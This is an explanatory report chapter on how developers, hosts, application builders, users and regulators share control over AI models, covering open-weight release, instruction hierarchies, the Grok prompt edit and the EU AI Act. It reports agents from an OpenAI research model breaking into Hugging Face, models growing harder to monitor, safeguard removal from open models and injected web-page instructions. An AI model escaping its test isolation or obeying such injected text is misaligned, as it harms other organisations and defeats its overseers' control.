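Concordia AI and Z.AI propose three categories for release decisions. A developer would publish a model if the risk remained acceptable even after hostile fine-tuning, restrict or stage the release if the risk was tolerable only with extra precautions, and suspend the release if the risk was unacceptable. They also argue that developers should set a stricter limit on dangerous abilities for open models than for hosted ones. That seems right, because developers can also use filters and monitoring to reduce the risk from a hosted model.

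The weakness of any such scheme is that developers apply it voluntarily. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

### Withholding part of a model or requiring a key

Researchers have proposed several options between hosted access and full release. In each, the developer distributes most of the model, or an encrypted version of it, and keeps something back.

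| Proposal | What the developer keeps | Evidence so far | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split model | Some layers of the network, which run on its servers | Security research mostly on small models | Attackers may reconstruct the missing layers, and constant exchanges with the server slow the model down |
| Withheld modules | Parts of the network trained to hold particular abilities | Small scale only | Nobody has shown that it works in a leading model |
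| Encrypted model | The ability to encrypt requests so the model can process them | Models with tens of millions of weights | Far too much computation for large models |
| Hardware lock | Control over which chips may run the model | Not shown for leading models | Users need specialised, secure hardware |

The encrypted model uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do calculations on data without decrypting it. gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion weights, more than a thousand times as many as the models that current methods can handle.

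Withholding modules looks the most attractive of these arrangements for open release, because users could still run everything they received without the developer's help. For example, a developer might publish a model's general scientific knowledge but keep back a module on dangerous viruses. The other three arrangements make users depend on the developer or on approved hardware, which takes away some of the independence that makes open weights useful. Casper and colleagues treat these three as possible steps towards a full release, not as open-weight releases.

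### Tracing copies

Once a model is public, a developer may still want to know which other models people have made from it. Casper and colleagues describe three groups of methods for finding this out.

A watermark is a hidden mark that identifies a model. Some watermarks depend on the software that generates the text, so anyone running the model can turn them off. Others are built into the weights, as a pattern in the numbers or an unusual response to a particular prompt. These are harder to remove, but ordinary changes such as fine-tuning, merging two models, and quantisation (storing each weight with less precision to save memory) can erase many current watermarks.

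Heritage inference compares the weights of two models to determine whether one descends from the other. Testing a single pair takes little compute, but mapping a whole repository would take millions of comparisons, and thousands of new models may be added each day. Current methods also work poorly on models that have several parents.

Proof of training would let a developer show cryptographically that it trained a model in a certain way, for example without a particular dataset. Such proofs currently take far too much computation to produce for large training runs.

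Tracing could help a developer warn the makers of derived models about a flaw, or help a repository find copies of a model it has banned. It can't stop a model from running, and investigators can't examine a copy that its owner keeps private.

### Repositories, hosts and licences

Most people get open models from a few websites. Hugging Face alone listed more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. A site's operator can refuse to list a model, ask users to identify themselves before downloading it, or remove it. Removal stops new downloads from that site, though copies may remain on other sites and on users' computers.

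Casper and colleagues note that repositories such as Hugging Face can struggle to identify models that break their policies, because they host so many models and thorough testing is expensive.

If a company that publishes its own open-weight models bought the main model repository, it would decide which of its competitors' models the site could list. Even if it promised to keep the site open, it would still have to choose how strictly to police harmful models.

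Companies that host open models for others have more direct control. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, needs about 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold it. Few individuals own that much hardware, so many people who want to use such a model will rent access from a host. The host can filter requests, keep logs and suspend accounts, as the developer of a closed model can.

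This control weakens as models get smaller. An eight-billion-weight model stored the same way takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good home graphics card. Quantisation shrinks models further. A skilled team can also remove the safeguards from an open model and publish the result, so that people who couldn't have done the work themselves can download it.

Licences are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were put to Chinese military use, which Meta's licence forbids. Restrictions can also be lost because people who upload modified versions of a model may not include the original terms. A licence works best against an identifiable company with something to lose, such as a commercial host, and hardly at all against an anonymous user.

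### Arguments for and against open weights

Developers worry about losing control of a model when they release its weights, but users often want a model that its developer can't control. A hospital with its own copy can analyse patient records without sending them to another company. A business can keep using a model it has tested without the risk that a supplier or government will switch it off overnight, as happened with Claude Fable 5. People can adapt a model to a language or profession that its developer had no commercial reason to serve.

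Academic research, including much of the work on how safeguards fail, also relies heavily on open weights. Closed models may have similar weaknesses that are harder for outsiders to find.

Another argument for open models is that if only a few companies hold capable models, they can decide who uses AI and on what terms. Open models give an alternative to smaller firms and poorer countries, few of which could afford to train a leading model themselves. Direct evidence of the economic benefit of open models is still limited. Özcan and colleagues cite a study's estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but that figure covers ordinary software as well as AI.

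The main argument against openness is that a few people can do great harm with a tool that millions use well. Supporters answer that defenders can use the same tool to find and repair flaws in their own systems without sending sensitive code to anyone. Zhang doubts that this benefit will offset the harm in cybersecurity, at least in the short term, because an attacker needs to find only one way in while a defender has to guard them all. The imbalance may be worse in biology, since developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than repairing a program.

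These objections apply to few models. Most open models are well behind the frontier, and restricting them would sacrifice privacy, research and competition for little safety. The developer of a model near the frontier should publish the weights only if a test like OpenAI's, with public thresholds, shows that even a modified version would not seriously help an attacker. If the model fails the test, the developer can still offer hosted access and repeat the test when defences have improved.

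## What application builders and users control

Most businesses that put a model into a product control it by writing instructions and deciding what it can access inside the product, without changing its weights. Their customers also direct it with each request, but only within limits that the business and the developer have set.

### How several parties' instructions become one text

A chat assistant receives a single stream of text. Software usually puts the application builder's system prompt before the customer's question, and the model's developer may also have inserted its own instructions. During the conversation, the software adds earlier messages, search results and file contents. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) call this a "prompt stack" in *Prompt Governance?* and point out that the parties who contribute to it can't fully see one another's instructions.

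The software labels each piece of the model's input with its source, and a user can't change a label by typing. During post-training, the developer teaches the model what the labels mean by training it on conversations in which two instructions conflict and rewarding answers that follow the higher-ranked instruction.

OpenAI publishes its ranking in the Model Spec. The edition of 29 October 2026 keeps essentially the same order of authority, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The table follows the October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025), which describes the order more fully. The third level takes its name from "developers", the Spec's term for application builders.

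| Level | Who writes the instructions | Example | Who can override them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only in the Spec and its detailed policies | No help with building a bomb | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in messages to the model | Rules that depend on a user's age | OpenAI |
| Developer | The application builder; OpenAI supplies some defaults | Discuss only our products | OpenAI |
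| User | The user; OpenAI supplies some defaults | Be truthful and objective | Builders and users, if they say so explicitly |
| Guideline | OpenAI | Avoid swearing | Builders and users, even by implication |
| No authority | Anyone | Text on a web page the model has opened | Not applicable |

A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. If a web page contains text telling the model to ignore its instructions, that text should have no effect unless someone with authority has told the model to follow the page. The model's own earlier messages also carry no authority, and builders can write such messages themselves and present them as the model's.

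To apply the ranking, the model should collect every instruction that might be relevant. It should then drop any that conflict with the wording or evident purpose of a higher-ranked one, that a later message at the same level has replaced, or that look like mistakes. If two root rules conflict, it should do nothing.

### What a builder may change

Builders using OpenAI's models can choose the assistant's subject, language, tone and format. They can also have the model argue from a particular point of view if they explicitly request it. The model shouldn't adopt a point of view merely because someone seems to want to hear it, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains.

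Neither builders nor users can lift the root and system rules, which are mostly prohibitions. Under the October edition, the model shouldn't get around a prohibition, for example by delegating the forbidden step to another system.

That edition moved the principle that a model should control the side effects of its actions from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly waive it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference. A builder that wants its product always to avoid certain side effects should put the limit in its own instructions, which outrank the user's.

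The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 ranks Anthropic first, then "operators" (its word for application builders), then users. The ranking is a guide to how much trust each party normally deserves, not a strict hierarchy. Claude should follow an unusual operator instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, as a new employee would, but should be less willing to do so as the possible harm grows.

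An operator can confine Claude to one task, give it another name or let users do more than the defaults allow, but can't make it work against those users. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere, give basic safety information when a life is at risk, and not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. A few hard constraints, such as the one against helping with weapons capable of mass casualties, apply whoever gives the instruction.

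Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Model Spec as rules for action and Anthropic's constitution as more concerned with character. The two companies also make different promises to people who use products that other businesses build on their models. OpenAI commits to giving ChatGPT's users easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information and to the important rules behind the model's behaviour. Subject to its usage policies, it encourages builders to do the same but doesn't require it.

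OpenAI justifies giving builders so much freedom partly on the grounds that builders who restrict their users too heavily will lose them to competitors. This argument is reasonable for a recipe app but much weaker for an assistant that an employer or a bank has chosen, because the user can't easily switch and may never learn what the builder forbade.

### A question about painkillers

Suppose a pharmacy chain builds a shopping assistant on an OpenAI model. In the system prompt, the chain instructs the model to recommend the chain's own ibuprofen to anyone in pain and never to send customers to another business. A customer writes that she has a sore knee and takes warfarin, which slows blood clotting. She wants only the name of a tablet. Taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding.

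OpenAI wants its model not to cause physical harm, the pharmacy wants a sale, and the customer wants a very short answer. The model should ignore the instruction to recommend ibuprofen. The pharmacy would probably agree, since it is unlikely to have considered warfarin patients when it wrote the prompt. The model should also say more than the customer asked for, because she would presumably want to know about the danger.

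The model can still follow the rest of both requests, since two sentences are enough to warn her and suggest that she ask the chain's own pharmacist. If she takes no other medicine and asks for a comparison with a rival shop's tablets, the pharmacy's instruction takes priority, even if she tells the model to ignore it. Claude should give much the same answers, because its constitution allows an operator to limit what Claude does for users but not to use Claude to harm them.

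### How reliably models follow the ranking

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering every part of the Model Spec that concerns text alone. In one conversation, the builder has told the model to always reply with a single haiku and nothing else, and the user asks for three to choose from. A model passes if it writes only one haiku.

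Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer passed if its median grade was at least 6. GPT-4o (2024) passed 72% of the tests, GPT-5 Thinking (2025) passed 89%, and GPT-5.4 Thinking (2026) passed 87%. Even the best model failed about 66 of the 596 conversations.

These rates cover everything in the Spec, including honesty and style, so they measure the ranking of instructions only indirectly, though Guo and Wolfe report that adherence to the ranking also improved. OpenAI wrote the rules, trained the models and built the grader. Some older models did worse partly because the Spec had changed since their training. The tests used simple, everyday conversations in which no one tried to trick the model, and they left out agents that take actions. Failure rates are likely to be higher against a determined attacker.

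Independent evidence on how well instructions control a model's behavior is mixed. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers published from 2022 to 2025. Some found that explicit instructions reduced unsafe answers or helped models settle conflicts between values. Others found that models remained unsafe for some uses despite explicit safety instructions, or followed the values their developers had trained into them more reliably than values a user supplied. One reviewed paper concluded that users are "essentially operating blind" because they can read a prompt but can't predict its effect.

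GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* finds significant gaps in the public evidence that models follow their specifications. There is hardly any such evidence yet for the October 2026 edition of OpenAI's specification. OpenAI acknowledged when it released this edition that current models don't fully reflect it, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

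Better training should raise the pass rate, but it won't turn the ranking into an access control. When a customer asks a bank's database for someone else's balance, software checks her permissions and refuses, however she words the request. A model has no such separate check. It processes the builder's instruction and the user's request in the same computation that produces the answer, so unusual phrasing can change which one it follows. A model that followed its builder's instructions in 99.9% of conversations would still break them in a thousand conversations a day on a service that handles a million.

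OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons for the shortfall. Training can lag behind the written rules, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently in new situations.

### One changed instruction in Grok

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects, including baseball. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt early on 14 May that directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic.

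A single edit to Grok's system prompt, the text placed before every request, changed what it told people across a large social network within hours, without any retraining. A system prompt can also fix a fault quickly, which is why OpenAI used one as its first remedy for GPT-4o's flattery.

xAI said the edit had bypassed its review process. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor the answers around the clock. Required review addresses the cause most directly. Publication helps outsiders notice a strange instruction, but they can't easily confirm that the published prompt is the one the service is running.

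xAI was developer, host and application builder all at once, but a small firm with hosted access faces the same risk from anyone who can edit its prompt. It should give that power to few people, require a second person to approve changes, and keep old versions so that it can restore one. It should also repeat its tests after each edit, because small differences in wording, such as "must" instead of "should", can affect how a model responds.

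### Safeguards that depend on the setting

A developer sells the same model to pharmacies, banks and game studios, and can't design safeguards for products it has never seen. OpenAI acknowledges that a model rarely has information about a user's full situation, what someone will do with the answer, or which safeguards exist around it. The model also can't determine from an API request whether there is a user separate from the builder.

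An application builder can enforce limits in ordinary software, and its most effective choice is which tools to give the model. For example, an assistant that answers questions about deliveries needs to read one customer's orders. If its credentials give it access to only those orders, it can't reveal anyone else's, however a request is worded. If it can read every order and is instructed not to disclose them, protecting other customers' orders depends entirely on the model following that instruction.

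Human approval matters most when a model can spend money or do something irreversible. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes several examples from the new Model Spec. Before booking a business trip to London, the model should propose limits, such as a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to finish the job. It must then stay within them even if breaking them would benefit the user. In another example, a user tells the model to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers, but the model must not invent a death in the family.

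In an accounting product, a model might have permission to pay a supplier's recurring bills below $5,000 without asking. The builder doesn't have to trust the model to stay within that limit, because the payment software can hold any larger payment, or any payment to a bank account that isn't on file, until an employee approves it. The builder has to be selective about which actions need approval, because someone who must approve 200 harmless actions a day will soon stop reading them.

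Builders also have facts that a general model lacks. A food delivery company knows which dishes contain peanuts, so it can check an order against the customer's recorded allergies before sending it. The pharmacy could run every recommendation through its database of drug interactions, which would catch the ibuprofen even if the model didn't.

Giving users notice is an easier but weaker measure. A builder can tell people that they are dealing with an AI, what it is meant for, which subjects it avoids and how to reach a person. It could also publish its system prompt, though most large providers keep theirs secret, partly to protect commercial information and make attacks harder. GovAI leaves open whether builders should publish their own specifications, with evidence that their products follow them. There is a good case for doing so in health and finance, where a hidden instruction could do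 a customer serious harm.

Builders can't rely on the developer's tests to show that their whole application works. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on responsible generative AI in *Who is Responsible?* and found that safety benchmarks cover bias and toxicity thoroughly but rarely cover failures of whole systems in which a model uses tools. For example, a model that passes every published test may still refund the wrong customer because the builder connected it to the wrong account.

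### What users can change

Users control their own requests and often a few settings. For example, ChatGPT offers custom instructions and a memory of earlier conversations. Users also decide what to disclose, and some services let them keep their conversations out of training.

A user's later instruction normally replaces an earlier one, even if the earlier one was meant to guard against the later one. Clubic describes a Model Spec example in which someone has asked ChatGPT to stop them ordering sweets on impulse. If they then ask for a chocolate dessert, the model should question the order once and place it if they confirm. Mowshowitz thinks people should be able to make such instructions harder to override. A delivery app could enforce this, for example by waiting a day before changing the setting.

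Users can influence a model collectively through ratings and complaints. Ratings helped cause GPT-4o's flattery, and complaints later helped expose it. A single user's report changes a product only if someone at the company reads it and can find the cause of the fault. If the report goes to the application builder, it may never reach the developer whose training caused the problem.

Users can also leave, which worries a company when many do it at once. Leaving is harder for users who have years of conversations stored in one service or are attached to a particular model, as the complaints over retired models showed.

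Users have little information to guide their choices. They usually can't see the system prompt or confirm which version of the model is answering. In a long conversation, ChatGPT may have dropped the early messages without their knowing. Personalisation is also hard to check. Under the Model Spec, someone who has mentioned being a committed Democrat should still get both sides of a Supreme Court decision unless they ask for a partisan account. A user could test this by asking again with memory switched off, but few people will think to.

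### Whom people hold responsible

In August 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 960 American adults online about who should address the potential harms of generative AI (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026, *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*). Each participant first considered one of 24 situations involving a fictional chatbot, such as asking it for nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy. They then answered in their own words and could name more than one party.

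Participants mentioned governments and regulators in 48.9% of answers and AI companies in 46.7%. Only 11.6% named AI users, 7.1% named the general public, and few named researchers or auditors. In 29.5% of answers, participants thought several parties should share the work. Participants often thought AI companies were best placed to act because "They built it", but wanted governments to make sure the companies did so.

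The sample doesn't represent the country. About 85% of participants had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a Pew Research Center survey. The invitation also mentioned generative AI, which probably attracted people interested in it. Li and colleagues cite an earlier American survey in which people gave considerably more responsibility to governments and individuals than to corporations. The low figure for users may therefore depend on who answered and how the researchers asked. The figure for AI companies also doesn't show how people would divide the work between a model's developer and the business that builds a product on it.

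### Is an informed user a safeguard?

Some participants wanted users to check what AI tells them and to think about when to use it at all. This kind of literacy can prevent harm. One person who used AI for recipes said they wouldn't do so for a friend with a nut allergy, because a mistake could be fatal. When users decide not to ask, their safety doesn't depend on a filter working. Users also know things that neither the builder nor the developer does, such as a dinner guest's allergies.

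One objection to relying on users' literacy is that it gives the work to the people with the least control. Li and colleagues think some participants assigned users "what may be undue responsibility", given how little accessible information companies provide about their models' limits. Their survey also shows that users' knowledge is partial. When participants imagined what might go wrong, they mostly thought of false or poor answers, which they can see for themselves, and rarely mentioned problems that begin earlier, such as how a developer collects its data. More than half of the AI users rated themselves proficient, and one participant described AI as "non biased and fact based".

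Checking a chatbot's answer also takes knowledge, and people often turn to AI because they lack it. Anyone can look up which African countries begin with K, as in one of the survey's scenarios. In another, the chatbot invents a local law that lets a homeowner move a fence two feet. A careful homeowner might search for the law, find nothing, and still not know whether the chatbot was wrong or the search had missed it. AI literacy also doesn't protect the neighbour, who never used the chatbot but loses part of a garden.

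AI literacy is worth teaching, and several participants suggested that schools and companies could do more to teach it. But it works best when a person reads an answer before acting on it and can easily check it. It helps much less when an agent has already made a payment, or when only the builder's records would reveal a fault. A pharmacy that can check for drug interactions automatically shouldn't replace that check with a warning to customers that AI can make mistakes.

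## How the law divides duties along the chain

Many participants in the Carnegie Mellon survey wanted governments to address the harms of generative AI. But a regulator usually has no copy of the model and doesn't run the software that serves it, so it has to make someone else act. For example, when the US Commerce Department wanted to keep foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, it sent Anthropic a letter, and Anthropic switched the model off.

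### What a regulator can do itself

On paper, the European Commission has unusually broad powers over general-purpose AI models, the versatile kind behind chatbots and agents. Its AI Office supervises these models and has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on them since 2 August 2026. According to the Commission, the office can request information, request access to a model for testing, require a company to reduce a risk, and fine it up to 3% of its global annual turnover. It can also request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

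*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission tests models. The Commission may demand the weights, the source code and access to the machines that host the model, including everything the company's employees can reach. It may also have the company turn off any logging that would record what the testers do. If it appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with the company in at least the previous 12 months. The company can object that an expert isn't independent, but it doesn't choose the expert. A company that receives a decision demanding access must comply by the date in the decision, whereas METR and Apollo had to negotiate for their access.

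This access lets the Commission find a fault, but the developer still has to correct it. In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this if the developer appears to have broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage.

Such an order would work well against a model that its developer hosts, but not against weights that people have already downloaded. The AI Act defines recalling an AI system as returning it to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling it (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A developer can't do any of these to downloaded copies of its model.

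### Roles and duties in the EU AI Act

The Act imposes most of its duties on "providers" and "deployers". A provider develops an AI model or system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. An AI system is a finished product, such as a chatbot. A system is "high-risk" if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or is used in one of eight sensitive areas, such as education or the administration of justice.

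| Role in the Act | Usual party | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Developer | Document the model for authorities and application builders; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Developer of a leading model | Also test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights | As above |
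| Provider of a high-risk system | Application builder | Assess the system against the Act's requirements and declare how accurate it is | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | An organisation such as a school or court | Follow the instructions, oversee the system and keep its logs; some must also assess its effect on fundamental rights | As above; 2 December 2027 for the rights assessment |
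| Provider or deployer of a chatbot or deepfake tool | Application builder or its customer | Tell people they are dealing with AI, and label or mark generated content | 2 August 2026 |

According to the European Commission, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will, but may argue that the model isn't among the most capable. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation as posing systemic risk.

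Most of these duties fall on someone who can carry them out, such as a developer who knows what data it trained on or an application builder who knows what its product is for. Some provisions refer to control directly, such as the one requiring a deployer of a high-risk system to keep the system's automatic logs only to the extent that it controls them. People who use AI in a purely personal capacity have no duties as deployers.

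The Act has no separate role for a host, a company that runs another firm's model, even though a host can filter requests and suspend accounts. A host may count as a distributor if it sells a finished system, but the definition of a distributor does not cover models. A business that rents out computers running someone else's open-weight model may therefore have few duties under the Act. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that gaps in the definitions make it unclear who bears a provider's duties in complex arrangements.

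The Act also requires little of many ordinary products. The hardware chain's assistant, which wrongly told a customer that two cleaning products were safe to mix, probably isn't high-risk. The chain would have to make sure customers knew they were talking to an AI, but the duties to test and document a high-risk system wouldn't apply.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The dates for high-risk systems come from the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Omnibus postponed the duties for these systems and added a prohibition. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent.

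A company that hosts an image generator can comply with the ban by filtering prompts and pictures. The ban also gives authorities a clear basis for acting against an identifiable company, such as a website that offers open models modified to make such images, but it won't disable a copy of a model on someone's home computer.

### The open-source exemptions

A developer that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence may be exempt from writing documentation for authorities and application builders, and from appointing a representative in the EU. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training content. To qualify for the exemption, it must publish the weights, let people use, modify and distribute the model, and charge nothing for it. A licence that caps the number of users, as some open-weight licences do, would probably not qualify.

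The exemption sensibly excludes models with systemic risk, but their developers must keep reducing risks that they can do little about once the weights are public.

Free and open-source AI systems are also exempt from most of the Act unless they are high-risk, do something the Act prohibits, or fall under the transparency rules for chatbots and generated content.

### When an adapter becomes a provider

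Under the Commission's guidelines, an adapter becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than one third of the computation that trained the original. Suppose a developer trained a model with 50 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens. At six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight per token, that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP. An adapter would become a provider if it used more than 10^24 FLOP, which is enough to train the whole model on about 3.3 trillion more tokens.

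Developers don't always publish how much computation they used. If the adapter doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines set its limit at one third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and one third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't.

| What the adapter knows | Limit for its own training | Tokens needed to reach it with 50 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| The original took 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 3.3 trillion |
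| Figure unknown; the model doesn't have systemic risk | One third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 110 billion |
| Figure unknown; the model has systemic risk | One third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 11 trillion |

The model in this example is below the systemic-risk threshold, so an adapter that didn't know the original figure would have a limit 30 times lower than one that did. An adapter planning a large project therefore has a reason to choose a developer that publishes its figures.

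Few adapters will come near any of these limits. Those that exceed one have to document only their own changes and new training data. The European Commission notes that the guidelines aren't legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Whether computation tracks safety

The computation used to modify a model is a poor guide to how the change affects safety. Training on 5,400 examples of insecure code was enough to make DeepSeek-V3.1 misaligned. At 500 tokens an example, the same training on the 50-billion-weight model would take about 8 × 10^17 FLOP, less than a millionth of the adapter's limit. Removing a model's refusals can take even less computation. By contrast, training an adapter on trillions of tokens to teach the model a neglected language might cross the limit without making the model more dangerous.

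The Commission deliberately set a high threshold for treating a modified model as a new one, so that most businesses could build on existing models without a heavy regulatory burden. Another good reason to keep the threshold high is that lowering it would give thousands of small developers who adapt models more documents to write without making them check whether the model still refuses harmful requests. A model provider's ordinary duties are mostly paperwork about training data and copyright, and they don't include that check.

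*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* describes a 2025 proposal by Hacker and Holweg to sort modifications by type instead. System prompts, connecting a model to a search tool and minor fine-tuning would count as insubstantial. Heavier fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and jailbreaking would count as substantial. This would cover someone who deliberately removes a model's refusals. It would be less useful for the hospital whose harmless-looking fine-tuning accidentally weakens them, because the hospital would probably class its change as minor.

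For high-risk systems, the Act treats a change as "substantial" if the original assessment didn't plan for it and it affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements, or if it alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) notes that an outside party that makes such a change becomes the system's provider, and that the first provider must, where relevant, tell the new one about known limitations and ways the system can fail.

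*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) gives an example in which fine-tuning cuts the rate at which a model recommends urgent medical care from 29.0% to 10.8%. The one-third rule would almost certainly not cover this change. A test based on effects could cover it, but that would require measuring the model before and after fine-tuning, and the Act gives no number at which a change becomes substantial.

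*Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the threshold for systemic risk counts only computation spent on training. A developer can also improve a model's results by letting it compute for longer on each answer, which adds nothing to the total. The Commission can partly make up for this by using its power to designate a model, but only if it notices the model.

Regulators also depend on developers to report their training computation honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical way to verify these reports. If a developer rents chips from a cloud company, that company's records could help check the figure, but there is no such outside record for a developer that uses its own data centres.

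### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training content and hadn't taken part in informal talks with the office.

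The Commission didn't name the recipients at first, but in October its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies (dpa, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on their agents' break-ins. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

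Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The Commission says it still prefers to start with technical discussions with developers. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) quotes an industry executive who expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year.

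The Commission is also building secure test environments so that it can examine leading models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Three civil society groups, joined by researchers and members of the European Parliament, complained in an open letter that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to verify claims about computation and test results. The power to demand a leading model's weights won't achieve much if the Commission lacks the staff and computers to test the model.

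Other parties in the chain can also report to the Commission. An application builder can file a complaint if it suspects that the developer of its model has broken the Act, and people who work for or with a developer can report anonymously through a secure inbox. The public complaint form doesn't cover the duties of model providers, which is a weakness because users are often the first to notice when an update has made a model worse.

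### Testing before release

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents that worried the Commission most. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

One argument against applying the exclusion is that it doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and agents that broke into a real company were certainly acting outside the laboratory. OpenAI could reply that it had planned an isolated test, and that the test didn't become a real-world one because the isolation failed. A more promising argument is that the provider of a model with systemic risk has to assess risks that may arise from developing the model, as well as from selling it. Bloomberg's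 sources say the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The guidelines also treat a model as being on the market if a company uses it for internal processes essential to a product or service it provides to others. The Act might therefore cover a research model that writes the code for a commercial chatbot, even if no customer sends the model a request.

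Exempting research makes sense for a university that trains a small model, but much less sense for a leading developer's internal agents, because nobody outside the company can stop them and they can harm other organisations before anything goes on sale. The EU should say explicitly that its duties for models with systemic risk apply from the start of training.

Agents also create problems for the Act after release. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act assumes each system has clear boundaries and a fairly stable level of risk. But an agent may choose new tools, recruit other agents and change its plan as it works. Before release, the developer can't document every combination of tools that an application builder will later connect to the agent.

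### American states, China and the White House

Rules elsewhere place duties on different parties.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Main demands | Whether that party can comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, passed in 2025 | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 FLOP, with more duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models; report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Yes |
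| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of leading models | Publish safety plans; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Yes |
| China's interim measures on generative AI, from August 2023 | Anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China | Remove illegal content, correct the model through further training, and pass a security assessment for some services | Not fully, if another company trained the model |
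| White House accord of September 2026 | The companies that signed, but not legally | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Yes, but no court can make them |

The two American state laws place duties on developers that control the training run, the weights and the logs, so these companies can comply. Both laws mostly require disclosure, and neither gives the state a power like the Commission's to demand a model's weights. SB 53, as enacted in California, also defines incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face break-in may not have been reportable on that ground.

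China regulates the public-facing service instead. A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's hosted model is responsible for what the chatbot produces. It can block an illegal answer, but it can't retrain a model whose weights it doesn't hold. Under Chinese technical guidance, such companies should use models that developers have already filed with the authorities, which reduces this problem. China's measures don't apply to models that a company or university develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so an accident during internal testing would fall outside them.

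President Trump announced the White House accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes it as nonbinding. The developers that signed control their own models, so they could carry out everything in the accord. But not all of their competitors signed, and a signatory that drops the outside auditor would face embarrassment rather than a penalty.

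### Liability and the manufacturer's control

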